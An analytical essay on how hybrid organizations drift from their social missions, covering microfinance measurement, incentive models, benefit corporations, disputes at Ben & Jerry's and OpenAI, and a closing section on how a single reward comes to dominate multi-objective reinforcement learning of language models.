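An MFI can read its profit from its own accounts every month, but it has to interview clients to learn whether they are becoming less poor. IESE Insight's *How to stay true to social goals under economic pressures*, a business school's summary of research on two Italian WISEs, suggests that organizations find economic goals easier to stick to because they are easier to measure. If that is right, this difference could cause a hybrid to drift even without pressure from investors or competitors, and better social measures might prevent it.

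### What makes social results hard to measure

Profit is measured in a single unit, and auditors check that accountants have followed set rules in calculating it. Some judgment remains, since lenders must estimate how many of their loans will go bad, but two auditors with the same books should reach similar figures. Cull and colleagues could compare lenders in 49 countries after adjusting their accounts for inflation, subsidized funding, donated goods and bad loans. They could not judge whether the subsidies were justified, because that would have required reliable data on social impact, and they called the evidence scant.

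Suppose a woman borrows $200 for a sewing machine and uses the income to keep her daughter in school. The schooling may not raise the daughter's earnings for ten years. There is no agreed way to add a year of school to a new roof or to fewer nights spent worrying about debt. And the lender deserves credit only for what wouldn't have happened without the loan, but nobody can observe what the woman would have done instead, which might have been to borrow from her brother.

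Even benefits paid in money can be hard to interpret. In *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders*, Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández (2022) calculated what 534 lenders paid in wages, taxes and interest. Lenders with smaller average loans paid more in wages relative to their assets, since small loans take more staff. A development worker could count those wages as local jobs, while an investor would see them as inefficiency.

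### An employee with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how measuring some parts of a job better than others can distort the work. They give the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

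In the model, an employer can't see effort directly and pays a bonus on an imperfect measure of each task. The employee dislikes uncertain pay, so a bonus on a noisy measure is expensive for the employer, who has to compensate the employee for the risk. If effort on one task makes the other no harder, and the measurement errors are unrelated, the best bonus rate for each task is

α = B / (1 + rCσ²)

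B is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, r is the employee's dislike of risk, C is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If B, r and C all equal 1, and the variance is 1 for financial work and 9 for social work, the best pay rates are 0.5 and 0.1. The employer values both kinds of work equally but pays five times as much for financial work because it can measure it better.

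Now suppose a loan officer faces those two rates and chooses financial effort f and social effort s. If each task has its own cost, equal to half the square of the effort, she maximizes

0.5f + 0.1s − ½f² − ½s²

and supplies 0.5 units of financial effort and 0.1 of social effort. She does less social work, but the financial bonus doesn't reduce it.

If both tasks draw on the same time and energy, the cost is half the square of the total, and she maximizes

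0.5f + 0.1s − ½(f + s)²

Moving one unit of effort from social to financial work now earns her another 0.4 without making her job harder or easier. She therefore puts 0.5 units of effort into financial work and none into social work.

Most jobs probably fall between these extremes. They can be modeled by adding a term kfs to the separate costs, with k between 0 (separate tasks) and 1 (a single pool of effort).

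| How strongly the tasks compete (k) | Financial effort | Social effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Social work is therefore neglected entirely only if it competes with financial work for the same effort, but the competition can be fairly weak. Social effort falls to zero once k reaches the ratio of the two bonus rates, which in this example is 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5).

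A sensible employer would change the rates. When both tasks draw on one pool of effort, the officer puts all of it into whichever task pays more, so an employer who needs both has to pay the same rate for each. If the employer needs them in equal amounts, the best common rate in this example is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is lower than either original rate because the officer's pay now varies with the noise in both measures.

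When an employer wants two tasks done but can't measure one of them, it may be best to pay no bonus for either. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner hiring a building contractor. Nobody can measure the contractor's care and courtesy, but the work is worthless without them, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do some without a bonus, and that within that limit they are willing to divide their effort as the employer asks.

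### What the microcredit trials found

The easiest social result for a lender to report is the number of loans it has made. To find out what those loans achieve, researchers have to compare people who could get them with similar people who couldn't. In 2015, an economics journal published together six randomized trials that did this, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) combined them with an earlier trial from the Philippines.

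In five of the seven trials, researchers randomly chose which communities would get more access to microcredit, usually through a new branch. In the other two, lenders made loans to randomly chosen borderline applicants. The studies lasted between 14 and 40 months, and annual interest rates ranged from 12 percent in Ethiopia to 100 percent in Mexico.

The estimates below are in dollars per household every two weeks, adjusted for price differences between countries. Under Meager's model, the true average effect has a 95 percent probability of lying within the range shown.

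| Outcome | Average effect of access | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Business profit | 6.8 | −3.0 to 24.5 |
| Business spending | 6.7 | −2.3 to 22.1 |
| Business revenue | 14.5 | −1.4 to 43.5 |
| Household consumption | 3.4 | −6.3 to 13.2 |
| Consumer durables | 1.8 | −3.9 to 8.3 |
| Temptation goods | −0.8 | −3.3 to 1.3 |

Households without the extra access averaged about $95 in business profit every two weeks, so the estimated gain is about 7 percent. Meager estimates about a 15 percent chance that the average effect on profit is negative and at most a 15 percent chance that it is $13 or more. This somewhat eases the fear that microcredit generally harms borrowers, but it doesn't support the early claim that small loans turn poor households into prosperous entrepreneurs.

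Three economists who reviewed these six careful trials in 2015 expected pooling them to reveal significant gains in profit, but Meager pooled them and found none.

Averages also hide who gains. Households that had no business before saw almost no change in profit, while those with business experience gained more on average, though the amount varied widely between places. Meager's later paper, *Aggregating distributional treatment effects*, found essentially no effect on profit from the 5th to the 75th percentile, and large but uncertain effects at the top.

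This is awkward for the usual measures of drift. A lender that moved from complete beginners to experienced traders might increase the profit its loans generate while reaching fewer of the poorest people. Average loan size could rise, and critics would call it drift, even though the loans were doing more good by this measure. (Experience isn't the same as wealth, of course, and some experienced traders are very poor.)

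The trials measure the effect of access to loans on whole groups, including people who never borrowed, so the effect on actual borrowers could be larger. They also provide little evidence about gains that take more than three or four years to appear. Still, a lender can't assume that every loan it makes improves someone's life.

Most lenders also could not run such a trial every year. Profits in the comparison group varied widely, with a standard deviation of $160, so a lender would need about 8,200 households with access and another 8,200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $7 effect at the usual level of significance. The answer would take years, whereas the lender closes its accounts every month.

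### Cheaper social measures

Hybrids that can't run trials have several cheaper options.

| Measure | What it measures | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty scorecard | How likely a household is to be poor | A few minutes per client | Recording a worse roof or fewer possessions |
| Social return on investment | Estimated value of benefits per dollar spent | Outcome data and analysts' time | Choosing generous values |
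| Social audit | Whether policies and conduct fit the mission | Reviewers' visits and staff time | Writing procedures that nobody follows |
| Client survey | What clients report about their lives and treatment | Repeated interviews | Supplying the names of satisfied clients |

A poverty scorecard gives points for easily checked facts, such as what the roof is made of or how many children live in the house. Analysts use a national household survey to convert the total into a probability that the household is poor. If 200 clients each have a 60 percent probability, about 120 of them are probably poor. At ten minutes each, scoring 20,000 new clients would take more than 3,300 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time employees, but scoring a random sample of 1,000 would take only 167 hours. Scorecards can go out of date. If televisions become cheap, households that own one will look richer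 than they are.

Scorecards would answer the question that average loan size answers so badly, namely whom a lender serves. They don't reveal whether its loans help.

Analysts try to answer that second question by calculating social return on investment, which puts a money value on the benefits. Suppose a French WISE receives the average subsidy of about €145,000 and ten of its workers find lasting jobs, each of which an analyst values at €30,000. The benefits are €300,000, or about €2.07 per euro of subsidy. But if six of the ten would have found work anyway, the return falls to €0.83, and the WISE appears to waste public money. The ratio looks as solid as a profit figure, but it depends mostly on a guess about what would have happened without the WISE.

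A social audit can uncover problems that the other measures miss, such as debt collectors who threaten borrowers. It is also vulnerable to decoupling, because an auditor can inspect a manual on the fair treatment of clients much more easily than what collectors say at a borrower's door. Auditors who want the organization to hire them again next year may also be less thorough.

Surveying clients directly avoids some of these problems. At 20 minutes per client, a survey the size of 60 Decibels' would take about 97 hours per lender. Clients may answer too favorably if they think their answers could affect their next loan, and a survey of current clients leaves out those who lost their land and left. Without a comparison group, a survey can't separate the effect of a loan from that of a good harvest.

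Combining a scorecard for new clients with a survey run by outsiders seems the most useful way to detect drift. Together they would show whether a lender was still reaching poor people and how it treated them, without anyone having to assign a monetary value to social outcomes such as a year of school.

### Two Italian recyclers

Tommaso Ramus and Antonino Vaccaro, whose work IESE Insight summarizes, followed two Italian WISEs in waste management over five years to study what happens when organizations try to recover from mission drift. Both employed people who struggle to find work, such as former prisoners and people with addictions, and both had abandoned or distorted their original purpose under financial strain.

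The first, which Ramus and Vaccaro call Alpha, looked for nonprofits, public bodies and volunteer groups that shared its social aims. It discussed possible projects with them, carried some out jointly, then measured the social results and reported them to its partners and staff. Ramus and Vaccaro conclude that Alpha recovered its mission.

Beta also measured and published its social results, but it did not involve outsiders in this way. Its managers found social figures harder to produce and defend than economic ones, and its staff came to see the reports as little more than marketing. Beta's president told the researchers, "we could probably transform into a traditional for-profit venture without changing anything."

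Beta is good evidence that reporting social results isn't enough to reverse drift. The evidence that outside partners make the difference is weaker. Alpha's managers may have sought partners because they still cared more about the mission, in which case Alpha might have recovered without them. The study includes no organization that worked with partners but didn't measure its results, so it can't show whether Alpha's social reports helped. Ramus and Vaccaro think the reports did help, by showing outsiders that Alpha's commitment was real.

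The partners could plausibly have helped because they knew the work. A volunteer group that runs a project with a WISE can see without a report whether the enterprise's workers get proper support, and it can complain or leave. That makes Alpha's partners similar to the guardrails at the data-entry business Digital Divide Data.

### Whether better measurement prevents drift

In the two-task model, measuring social work more accurately would let the employer pay more for it and so reduce its neglect, but only if the measure covers the social work that matters. If the loan officer with one pool of effort gets 0.6 for each unit of effort spent on enrolling women, and still 0.5 for financial work, she will put all her effort into enrolling women and none into checking whether they can afford the loans. The lender's social figures would improve even though its clients could be worse off than before.

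Something like this may already have happened with average loan size, if D'Espallier and colleagues are right that some lenders kept loans small to satisfy donors and raised interest rates instead. Outright cheating is also possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

Intrinsic motivation, or caring about the work for its own sake, can keep people working on tasks that nobody measures. If the loan officer values each unit of social effort at 0.45 on top of her original bonus of 0.1, it is worth 0.55 to her, more than the 0.5 she gets for financial work. If effort on one task did not make the other harder, she would supply 0.55 units of social effort and 0.5 of financial effort. If both tasks drew on one pool of effort, she would do only social work, and the lender might go bankrupt.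 Raising the financial bonus to 0.6 would then switch her entirely to financial work. The model treats her motivation as fixed, but if bonuses made her care less about her clients, the case for a fixed salary would be stronger.

An employer can also protect social work without measuring it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it helps to put easily measured tasks and other tasks in separate jobs, with stronger bonuses for the easily measured ones. The French WISEs that gave production to supervisors and counselling to social workers divided the work in much this way. A supervisor with a bonus for output then has no counselling duties to neglect, although he can still try to keep workers from leaving production for counselling.

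In the model, rules can also substitute for bonuses by removing the better-paid alternative. A lender could forbid large loans at some branches, so that officers there had no better-paid work than serving poor clients. But a successful client who needed a larger loan would then have to go elsewhere.

The cash crisis at Digital Divide Data is also evidence that organizations don't always pay most attention to what is easiest to measure. The board overlooked the shortage even though cash is much easier to measure than the welfare of operators. A number influences an organization only if someone reads it and has a reason to act on it, and investors usually give managers stronger reasons to act on profit than anyone gives them to act on a poverty score.

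### How lenders pay their loan officers

In microfinance, the two-task model should apply most directly to staff bonuses. If a loan officer earns 1 percent of everything she lends, a loan of 400 pays her 4 and a loan of 100 pays her 1, for roughly the same work. A flat bonus per client would remove her incentive to favor large loans but would also reward her for signing up people who can't repay. If the lender reduced the bonus for late payments, the officer might avoid the poorest applicants because their incomes are less predictable.

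There is little evidence on how such schemes affect the mission. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues cite research from 2019 that identifies loan officers as a source of drift in otherwise well-intentioned lenders. Bolivia's consumer lenders paid commissions and lent recklessly in the late 1990s, but they were never committed to the poor, so they may have chosen commissions because they wanted fast growth regardless of the consequences.

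Research on ordinary companies offers some indirect support for the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of whether electronics firms employed their own salespeople or used independent representatives. The best predictor of employing salespeople was the difficulty of measuring what each person sold. This fits the prediction that firms avoid strong incentives when they can't measure the work well, but it doesn't show what happens to a social mission when a lender uses strong incentives anyway.

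The seven microcredit trials can't fill this gap because they randomized access to loans, not how lenders paid their staff. A lender with many branches could test the effect of pay fairly cheaply by introducing a new bonus formula at half of them, then comparing how poor the new clients were and how many later struggled to repay. BancoSol's experience suggests that changing pay wouldn't solve everything, because its officers' main problem was a lack of training.

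## Whether ownership, legal form and governance protect a mission

One side of the debate on governance holds that a mission lasts only if someone has the power to enforce it against managers and owners. A lender could pay its officers a flat salary, reserve some branches for small loans and survey its new clients every year, but a new owner could end all three policies within a month. The other side thinks that funders eventually override legal arrangements, because an organization that can't pay its staff has to accept a funder's terms even if they conflict with its charter.

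Ebrahim and colleagues identify two accountability problems in social enterprises, which must answer for both social and commercial results and to several groups with different interests. Since investors have more leverage than poor clients, a board with formal duties to both may worry only about the investors. They see limits to what new legal forms can do about these problems and give the board a central role in setting priorities. Whether the board protects the mission then depends largely on who appoints it and what it can forbid.

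### Lenders that became companies

When a nonprofit lender becomes a company, it gains shareholders, usually comes under a banking supervisor, and can often take deposits. If the nonprofit form protects a mission, drift should begin or speed up after the conversion.

Women's World Banking, a network of lenders that serve women, tracked 27 microfinance institutions that converted from nonprofits, using data from 2002 to 2006. About a third converted in the 1990s and the rest from 2002 onward. Frank's *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift* compares them with about 25 similar lenders that stayed nonprofit.

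| Average per lender | Converted, 2002 | Converted, 2006 | Nonprofit, 2002 | Nonprofit, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total lending | $26 million | $97 million | $20 million | $43 million |
| Borrowers | 35,000 | 131,000 | 40,000 | 82,000 |
| Loan size | $867 | $975 | $303 | $557 |

The figures in the table imply that the converted lenders grew about 39 percent a year, compared with about 20 percent for the nonprofits. Frank puts the converted lenders' growth at about 30 percent a year, but that calculation spreads four years of growth over five.

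The table hardly supports Frank's conclusion that conversion tends to lead to larger loans. The average loan rose by 12 percent at the converted lenders and by 84 percent at the nonprofits. The converted group already made much larger loans in 2002, when about two-thirds of its members had not yet converted or were just converting. Lenders with larger loans may have been more likely to convert, although the early converters could also have raised the group's average. Dividing each group's total lending by its number of borrowers, which gives large lenders more weight, shows almost no change in average loan size in either group.

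The fall in women's share of borrowers is more worrying. It dropped from 88 percent two years before conversion to 60 percent four years after, while rising slightly at the nonprofits. Some of the fall could come from changes in the sample, since lenders that converted in 2005 had no fourth year to report. The number of women borrowers also rose in both groups. Still, a lender that exists to serve women but adds mostly male borrowers as it grows has probably changed its priorities.

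Frank also found very few cases of development organizations selling their shares to commercial investors, so the comparison can't show what happens when sympathetic owners leave, as they later did in Cambodia. A statistical attempt to isolate the effect of conversion was inconclusive because the sample was too small. Frank calls Women's World Banking neutral in the debate, but it advised lenders on converting and was about to launch a fund to buy shares in them.

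In *From NGOs to banks*, D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016) followed 66 lenders through conversion. The average loan rose from $566 before conversion to $1,368 afterwards, and also rose relative to national income. Loan sizes had been growing modestly, then jumped in the year of conversion and the year after. This timing is better evidence that conversion matters than a gap between two groups of lenders would be.

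Clients also paid less, as lenders' income from loans fell from 39.5 to 33.6 percent of the amount lent. D'Espallier and colleagues used each lender's earlier figures to predict what it would have charged had it stayed a nonprofit, and attributed 3.9 percentage points of the drop to conversion. The lower charges may be connected to the larger loans, which cost less per dollar to administer. A poor woman who still borrowed $100 might therefore have saved little.

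The study has no comparison group and can't distinguish larger loans to old clients from loans to new, richer ones, so D'Espallier and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out mission drift. At least one lender, the nonprofit MI-BOSPO, wanted to convert partly so that it could make larger loans, because Bosnian law barred it from lending more than about $8,000 to anyone. Its director told Frank that small loans to women earned little, and that after converting, MI-BOSPO might lend to men to help cover the cost of those loans. She did not expect men to exceed 20 to 25 percent of clients, but MI-BOSPO had set no formal target.

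CARD Bank in the Philippines converted into a company without outside investors, using its members' savings and its own past profits. Its women clients owned 29 percent of the shares, and all its borrowers were still women when Frank interviewed its founder. The case shows that a lender can become a company without giving control to outsiders. It doesn't prove that client ownership kept the bank serving women, because its founders had planned the arrangement from the start.

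### Seats on the board and power over decisions

Mair and colleagues asked the 70 social enterprises in their survey who sat on their boards and which decisions the boards had to approve. The organizations had also classified themselves as for-profit, nonprofit or something in between.

| | For-profit (22) | In between (36) | Nonprofit (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards that include funders | 62% | 28% | 27% |
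| Boards that include the people served | 19% | 25% | 64% |
| Average number of members | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Strategic decisions needing approval | 77% | 71% | 53% |
| Financial decisions needing approval | 79% | 76% | 58% |
| Staffing decisions needing approval | 34% | 54% | 25% |

Mair and colleagues call the first and last groups conforming hybrids, because each follows the conventions of one logic. For-profits have small boards that include funders, and nonprofits have large boards that can include the people they serve. The middle group, which they call dissenting hybrids, combines large boards with the stronger powers typical of companies. It also gives its boards more say over pay and succession than either of the other groups does.

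Beneficiaries are most likely to sit on the boards with the least power. For example, a former street child on a nonprofit's board may represent other children well but never vote on the budget. Most dissenting hybrids leave both funders and beneficiaries off the board. Mair and colleagues interpret this as a way to resist pressure from either group, but it also leaves nobody on the board with much to lose personally if the mission drifts.

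Some conforming hybrids are genuine hybrids. Belu Water, a British company with an ordinary commercial board, gives all its profits to the charity WaterAid. The dissenting group includes Compartamos, which divided its board between commercial and nonprofit representatives and still went ahead with its share sale. The survey didn't link governance to results, so it can't show which arrangement protects a mission better.

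In *Strengthening hybrid board governance* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Battilana, Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay recommend boards that include people with both social and commercial experience, but warn that such boards often split into factions. At IDEES, a French work integration enterprise, the chair met members individually between meetings and explained each side's position to the other, and the whole board regularly had dinner together. This advice is sensible for a board whose members all want to keep both missions, but it helps less when the threat comes from an owner who can ignore the board.

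### What a benefit corporation has to do

A benefit corporation is a company whose legal charter commits it to a public benefit as well as to its shareholders. Most American states allow the form, though their rules differ somewhat. In Delaware, where many large companies register, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the benefit named in its charter. They must report to shareholders on their progress at least every two years. Many other states require companies to assess themselves against an outside standard and publish the result.

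The duty to balance interests leaves directors a lot of freedom. A bakery that promises jobs to former prisoners could cut the number it employs from forty to ten in a bad year, and its directors could say they had weighed everyone's interests. A court would be reluctant to overrule them if they were informed, had no personal stake and made a decision that a reasonable person could defend.

The former prisoners couldn't sue under the Delaware statute, which gives that right only to shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company, or $2 million of shares if that is less and the company is listed on a stock exchange. In an unlisted company worth $10 billion, they would need $200 million of shares. People with that much invested in a company rarely want to sue it for putting profit ahead of its mission, and such lawsuits have been very rare. Shareholders can also vote to abandon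 the legal form, and since 2020 a simple majority has been enough in Delaware unless the charter requires more.

Reiser (2011), in *Benefit Corporations*, predicted that without robust ways to enforce both missions, the benefit corporation would struggle to attract new funding or give social enterprise a trustworthy brand. Reiser contrasts this form with Britain's community interest company, created in 2004, which may pay only limited dividends and must keep its remaining assets and earnings for the community. An asset lock like this is easier to enforce than a duty to balance interests, because an accountant can check whether a payment exceeded the limit. It also makes the shares less attractive to investors, so a company that needs a lot of capital will probably avoid the form.

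According to a 2014 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, special statutes for hybrids, including the benefit corporation, had largely been ineffective at helping such firms form and grow. Well-known companies such as Warby Parker and Allbirds have adopted the benefit corporation form, so the verdict on its popularity looks dated. But there is little good evidence on whether the form changes what companies do. Founders who choose it usually care about a cause already, and their companies might have behaved the same way without it. A fair test would follow companies that adopted the form and similar ones that didn't, especially after the founders had sold their shares.

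The clothing company Patagonia was already a benefit corporation, but its owners apparently wanted stronger protection for its mission. In 2022, the company announced the transfer of all its voting shares to a trust and all its other shares to a nonprofit. A future buyer can't simply outvote the trust, as it could outvote scattered shareholders. The arrangement is promising but largely untested, because the trustees have yet to face a serious conflict between the company's survival and its environmental goals.

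### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods multinational, bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board. The board's members largely chose their own successors, so Unilever could not fill it with its own people.

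The two sets of powers came into conflict in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory because its board considered sales there inconsistent with the company's values. Unilever controlled the Israeli business and sold it the next year to the local licensee, which kept selling there. The board sued to stop the transfer. A judge refused to block it while the case went on, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

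In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, claiming that Unilever had stopped it from publicly supporting Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza. It added in March 2025 that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because of the brand's activism and without properly consulting the board. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September and said the independence promised in 2000 was gone.

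Unilever rejected the claims. It said it still supported the brand's social mission, but that the board had moved from causes such as fair trade into divisive political disputes outside its authority. In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum said an outside review had found that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria for serving. New rules then limited members to nine years, which made her and other long-serving members ineligible. Magnum described this as better governance. Mittal and the founders saw it as an attempt to take over the one body that could resist the owner.

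The owner's ability to change who qualifies for the board matters more than the wording of the board's responsibilities. Still, the company reasonably argues that an independent board also needs rules, and directors who choose their own successors can drift too. The agreement also left "social mission" open to interpretation, so both sides could argue over its meaning in court. Even so, the board got further than most. It had a contract it could sue under, and for two decades the brand campaigned on subjects that few multinationals would address.

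### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, limiting the first investors to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and almost all the directors who had opposed him left. Stanford Social Innovation Review uses the episode to illustrate conflict on a mixed board, but the staff could still have left even if the directors had got along better. The board had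 full legal authority to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the organization running without him. The episode is an imperfect test of conflict between mission and profit because the board's stated complaint was about honesty.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The company said it needed far more capital than donors could provide and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Critics, including former employees and legal scholars, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that the nonprofit was giving up the control that protected its mission, and that money could not replace that control.

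OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, following discussions with both attorneys general. The revised plan, completed that October, gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the new corporation and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and the plan removed the caps on profit. As a condition of not objecting, the attorneys general required directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release.

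OpenAI presents the result as a stronger version of the original arrangement, with a foundation whose shares were worth about $130 billion. Critics reply that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors would have to overrule themselves. They also point out that most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it gains when the company earns more. Both criticisms are serious, but the new structure still leaves the nonprofit with much more power than the December 2024 plan would have.

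Anthropic, a rival AI developer and also a public benefit corporation, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

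The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it adopted the pledge. Such a voluntary commitment is most valuable when keeping it means falling behind a rival, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to revise it. Because Anthropic announced the change openly, outsiders could at least see and criticize it. Under the definition used for hybrids, an open revision isn't drift by itself, though it can make later drift easier.

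### Which powers have stopped a change

The attorneys general came closest to stopping a change of control. OpenAI needed them not to object, and they didn't depend on it for money or jobs. French officials had a similar advantage over work integration enterprises, which needed state accreditation to receive subsidies. In both cases the organization had to satisfy a public authority before it could go ahead. The Ben & Jerry's board, by contrast, could go to court only after Unilever had agreed to sell the Israeli business, and judges are reluctant to undo a sale.

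A veto is most useful if it covers the transaction itself, for example by requiring the board's written consent for any sale. A board with authority only over "the mission" has to persuade a court that a sale affects the mission.

The power to appoint and dismiss leaders has a mixed record. OpenAI's board used it to dismiss Altman, but he returned five days later because the staff and Microsoft had alternatives to OpenAI. It worked better for the owner of Ben & Jerry's, which had the money and patience to outlast its opponents. Directors who want to use this power against a chief executive probably need a successor ready and enough cash for the organization to survive the first month.

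Ownership is in principle the strongest power, because no one can outbid an owner who refuses to sell. But it doesn't protect a mission from the owners' own decisions. Nonprofits and public investors held most of Compartamos before the share sale and chose to sell part of it, and development funders chose to leave Cambodia. A trust that may never sell, like Patagonia's, removes that choice but makes new capital harder to raise.

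These powers work best against large, visible changes such as a sale or a new charter. They would not reveal that a lender's officers had begun to favour better-off applicants. To help detect this shift, a banking supervisor could ask, before approving a change of owner, for the poverty rate among each year's new clients and a commitment to keep reporting it.

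## When training an AI system on several objectives lets one take over

Developers often want an AI system to meet several objectives, so they train it on a score for each. For example, they might score a language model on whether it solves maths problems correctly and on how short its answers are. The model may then get much better at one objective and worse at the other, like an employee with two bonuses who neglects the task that pays less. But researchers can rerun a training process with one setting changed, which they can rarely do with an organization.

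This training usually uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and a program or another model gives the answer a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of prompts, the model tends to produce whatever earned high rewards, even if its developers wanted something else.

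### Turning two objectives into one number

The algorithm needs a single number by which to compare answers. Developers get one by scalarization, which means turning several objectives into one number, usually a weighted sum. If an answer scores a on the first objective and b on the second, and the first has weight w, the total is

wa + (1 − w)b

Some balanced results can't win at any weighting of the objectives. If three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and the objectives have weights w and 1 − w, the options' totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced option always loses. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 also switches the winner abruptly from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the balanced option scored (0.7, 0.7) instead, it would win at any w between 0.3 and 0.7, and developers could get the weight badly wrong without losing either objective.

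Whether one objective takes over therefore depends on the available trade-offs as well as the weights. All three options in the first example are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that weighted sums find only some of the Pareto-optimal options, a subset called the convex coverage set.

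A system that misses the balanced option can still do well on average. If it chose (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, it would average 0.5 on each objective, which is better than the balanced option's 0.45. For a delivery robot that has to be fast and save fuel over many trips, the average may be all that matters. But alternating is a poor substitute when every answer has to meet both objectives. Someone with a medical question, for example, needs an answer that is both safe and useful, and gains little from a chatbot that provides only one of these at a time.

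### How GRPO compares answers

Many developers now use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is cheaper than older methods because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, or how much better it scored than the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

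Here r is the answer's total reward. The advantage determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the answer, and a negative advantage makes similar answers less likely.

This formula discards information when r is a sum of several rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the first answer meets neither objective and the second meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the second answer meets both, so the totals are (0, 2). The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, so the model gets no more reinforcement for meeting both objectives than for meeting one. With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which answer scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

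Larger groups preserve more information about the size of the differences, but answers with the same total reward still receive the same advantage, whichever rewards make up that total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves this for any number of rewards.

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. The totals (0, 2) now produce advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for (0, 1). Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

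In another example, Liu and colleagues write that GDPO avoids the zero advantages GRPO produces, but with equal weights it gives zeros too. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, but each answer's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the normalized rewards cancel.

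GDPO gives such answers different advantages if one reward is rarer than the other. Suppose one answer in a group of four meets only the first objective, two meet only the second, and one meets neither. GRPO gives the three answers that meet an objective the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer that meets the rarer objective and 0.37 to each of the two that meet the more common one.

### Why the reward that varies most has the most influence

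Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any amount that all its answers share, so adding 100 points to every answer's reward would change no advantage. A reward influences training through how much it varies between answers.

Suppose two independent rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The standard deviation of their sum is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. The sum has a correlation of about 0.995 with the first reward and 0.10 with the second, so a developer who expects equal weights to make the objectives count equally is training almost entirely on the first. Giving the second reward ten times the weight would correct this, but only until the standard deviations changed, as they usually do when the model improves.

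*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect during training. The researchers trained small versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on maths problems without giving them the right answers. One reward depended on how many of a model's answers to a problem agreed, and the other on how confident the model was in the words it chose. Both had a weight of 0.5. When the researchers added the two rewards before normalizing them, the confidence reward contributed 10 to 20 times as much to each update as the agreement reward. When they normalized the rewards separately, the contributions were of similar size.

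Separate normalization also improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 73.0 percent with it and 69.4 percent without it, and by training step 280 was 67.2 percent with it and 46.5 percent without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the true gap could be quite different. However, the measured contributions to the updates are direct evidence that one reward had taken over.

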